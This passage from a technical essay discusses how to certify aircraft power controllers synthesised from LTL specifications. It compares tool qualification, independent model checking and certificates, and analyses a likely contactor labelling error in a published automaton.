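The developer could qualify the synthesis tool, as has been done for compiler-like code generators. This would be expensive for the software behind the power controller, where one program prepares the specification, another solves the game, and a script turns the automaton into code. Qualification also relies on tests of the tool, and no set of tests can include every specification engineers might write later.

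There are good reasons to expect bugs in synthesis tools. Many of them rely on translators from LTL to automata. In 2002 Heikki Tauriainen and Keijo Heljanko reported on a program that gave random formulas to several such translators, compared the results, and found errors in several of them. The organisers of the synthesis competition run a model checker on the circuits that the tools produce instead of assuming the circuits are correct by construction.

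The aircraft papers contain a possible example of a translation error. The automaton printed by Rogersten and colleagues has four states:

| State | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | healthy | healthy | closed | closed | open |
| 1 | failed | failed | open | open | open |
| 2 | failed | healthy | closed | open | closed |
| 3 | healthy | failed | open | closed | closed |

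C3 links the two AC buses. If C1 belongs to generator 1, as it does in Xu's diagrams, state 2 connects both buses to the failed generator and disconnects the working one. State 3 has the same error with the generators reversed, so the labels of C1 and C2 are probably swapped. The 2014 slides show the same automaton next to some generated code. When generator 1 has failed and generator 2 is healthy, that code opens both C1 and C2, so neither bus gets power even if the labels are swapped. The code is probably a simplified illustration rather than what ran on the hardware, but a developer who checked only the automaton would have missed this error.

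The developer could run an independent model checker on every controller instead of qualifying the synthesis tool. This is like validating each plan from an untrusted planner, except that the model checker covers every permitted sequence of failures. A controller with 2,049 states is small for a model checker, and checking is easier than synthesis because the controller's choices are already fixed. Under DO-330, the synthesis tool would then need no qualification for the properties checked, and the model checker would need it only at a much lower level. The model checker should read the generated code rather than the automaton, and share as little software as possible with the synthesis tool. If both used the same faulty formula translator, the model checker could accept an incorrect controller.

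A certificate makes the checker simpler still. The synthesis tool delivers the controller together with evidence that a small program can verify. The power requirements printed above are all safety properties, for which the evidence can be an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For B1, suppose the controller restores power as soon as C1 opens. While B1 waits for C1, the following holds:

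θ = x

Here x is the clock that measures how long C1 has been opening. Both x and θ are 0 when generator 1 fails, and each further step of waiting adds 1 to both. The model assumes that x never exceeds 2, so C1 must be open by the time θ reaches 3, and B1 then gets its power back. The checker only has to confirm that this reasoning works for every step of the controller, regardless of how the tool found the invariant. Bounded synthesis already produces such a proof.

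| Fault | Qualified synthesis tool | Independent model checker | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool mishandles an unusual formula | missed if no test of the tool covers it | found, unless the checker has the same bug | found, if the checker reads the original formulas |
| automaton turned into wrong code | missed unless the translator is qualified too | found only if it checks the code | found only if the certificate covers the code |
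| formula wrong or missing | missed | missed | missed |
| both rectifier units fail | missed | missed | missed |
| hardware slower than the model | missed | missed | missed |

For a controller of this size, independent model checking seems the most practical today, because model checkers already exist and the developer can change the synthesis tool freely. Certificates would be better in the long run, since an auditor can understand a checker of a few hundred lines much more easily than a model checker. Neither method addresses the faults in the last three rows, which are the ones that occurred in the aircraft work.

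The tool detects some errors in the specification by itself. Xu and colleagues' paper lists C3 instead of C4 as the contactor for generator 4. If the formulas contained that mistake, a failure of generator 4 would force the controller to disconnect generator 3 as well. If generator 3 were the only healthy one left, the essential buses would lose power permanently, so the tool would have rejected the specification. The mistake must therefore be in the text only, provided the other formulas are as printed.

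### The position in 2026

No aircraft controller synthesised from LTL appears to have been certified. The 2014 slides list "design for certification" as a practical benefit, but the published work on aircraft power goes no further than simulations and the tabletop model. Authorities approve software as part of a particular aircraft or piece of equipment, so no single certificate could cover all the future controllers a synthesis tool produces.

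DO-178C and its supplements still appear to be the relevant standards in 2026, and they neither forbid synthesis nor provide a specific route to certification for it. DO-333 discusses proof, model checking and abstract interpretation as ways of analysing existing software. A developer could submit a synthesised controller under these rules by treating the synthesis tool as untrusted and verifying its output.

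In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) consider the biggest barrier to certification to be ensuring that the assumptions from earlier stages of engineering agree with the formal model. The power controller supports that view. A model checker could verify its 2,049 states quickly, but only engineers who know the aircraft can say how often two rectifier units fail together.
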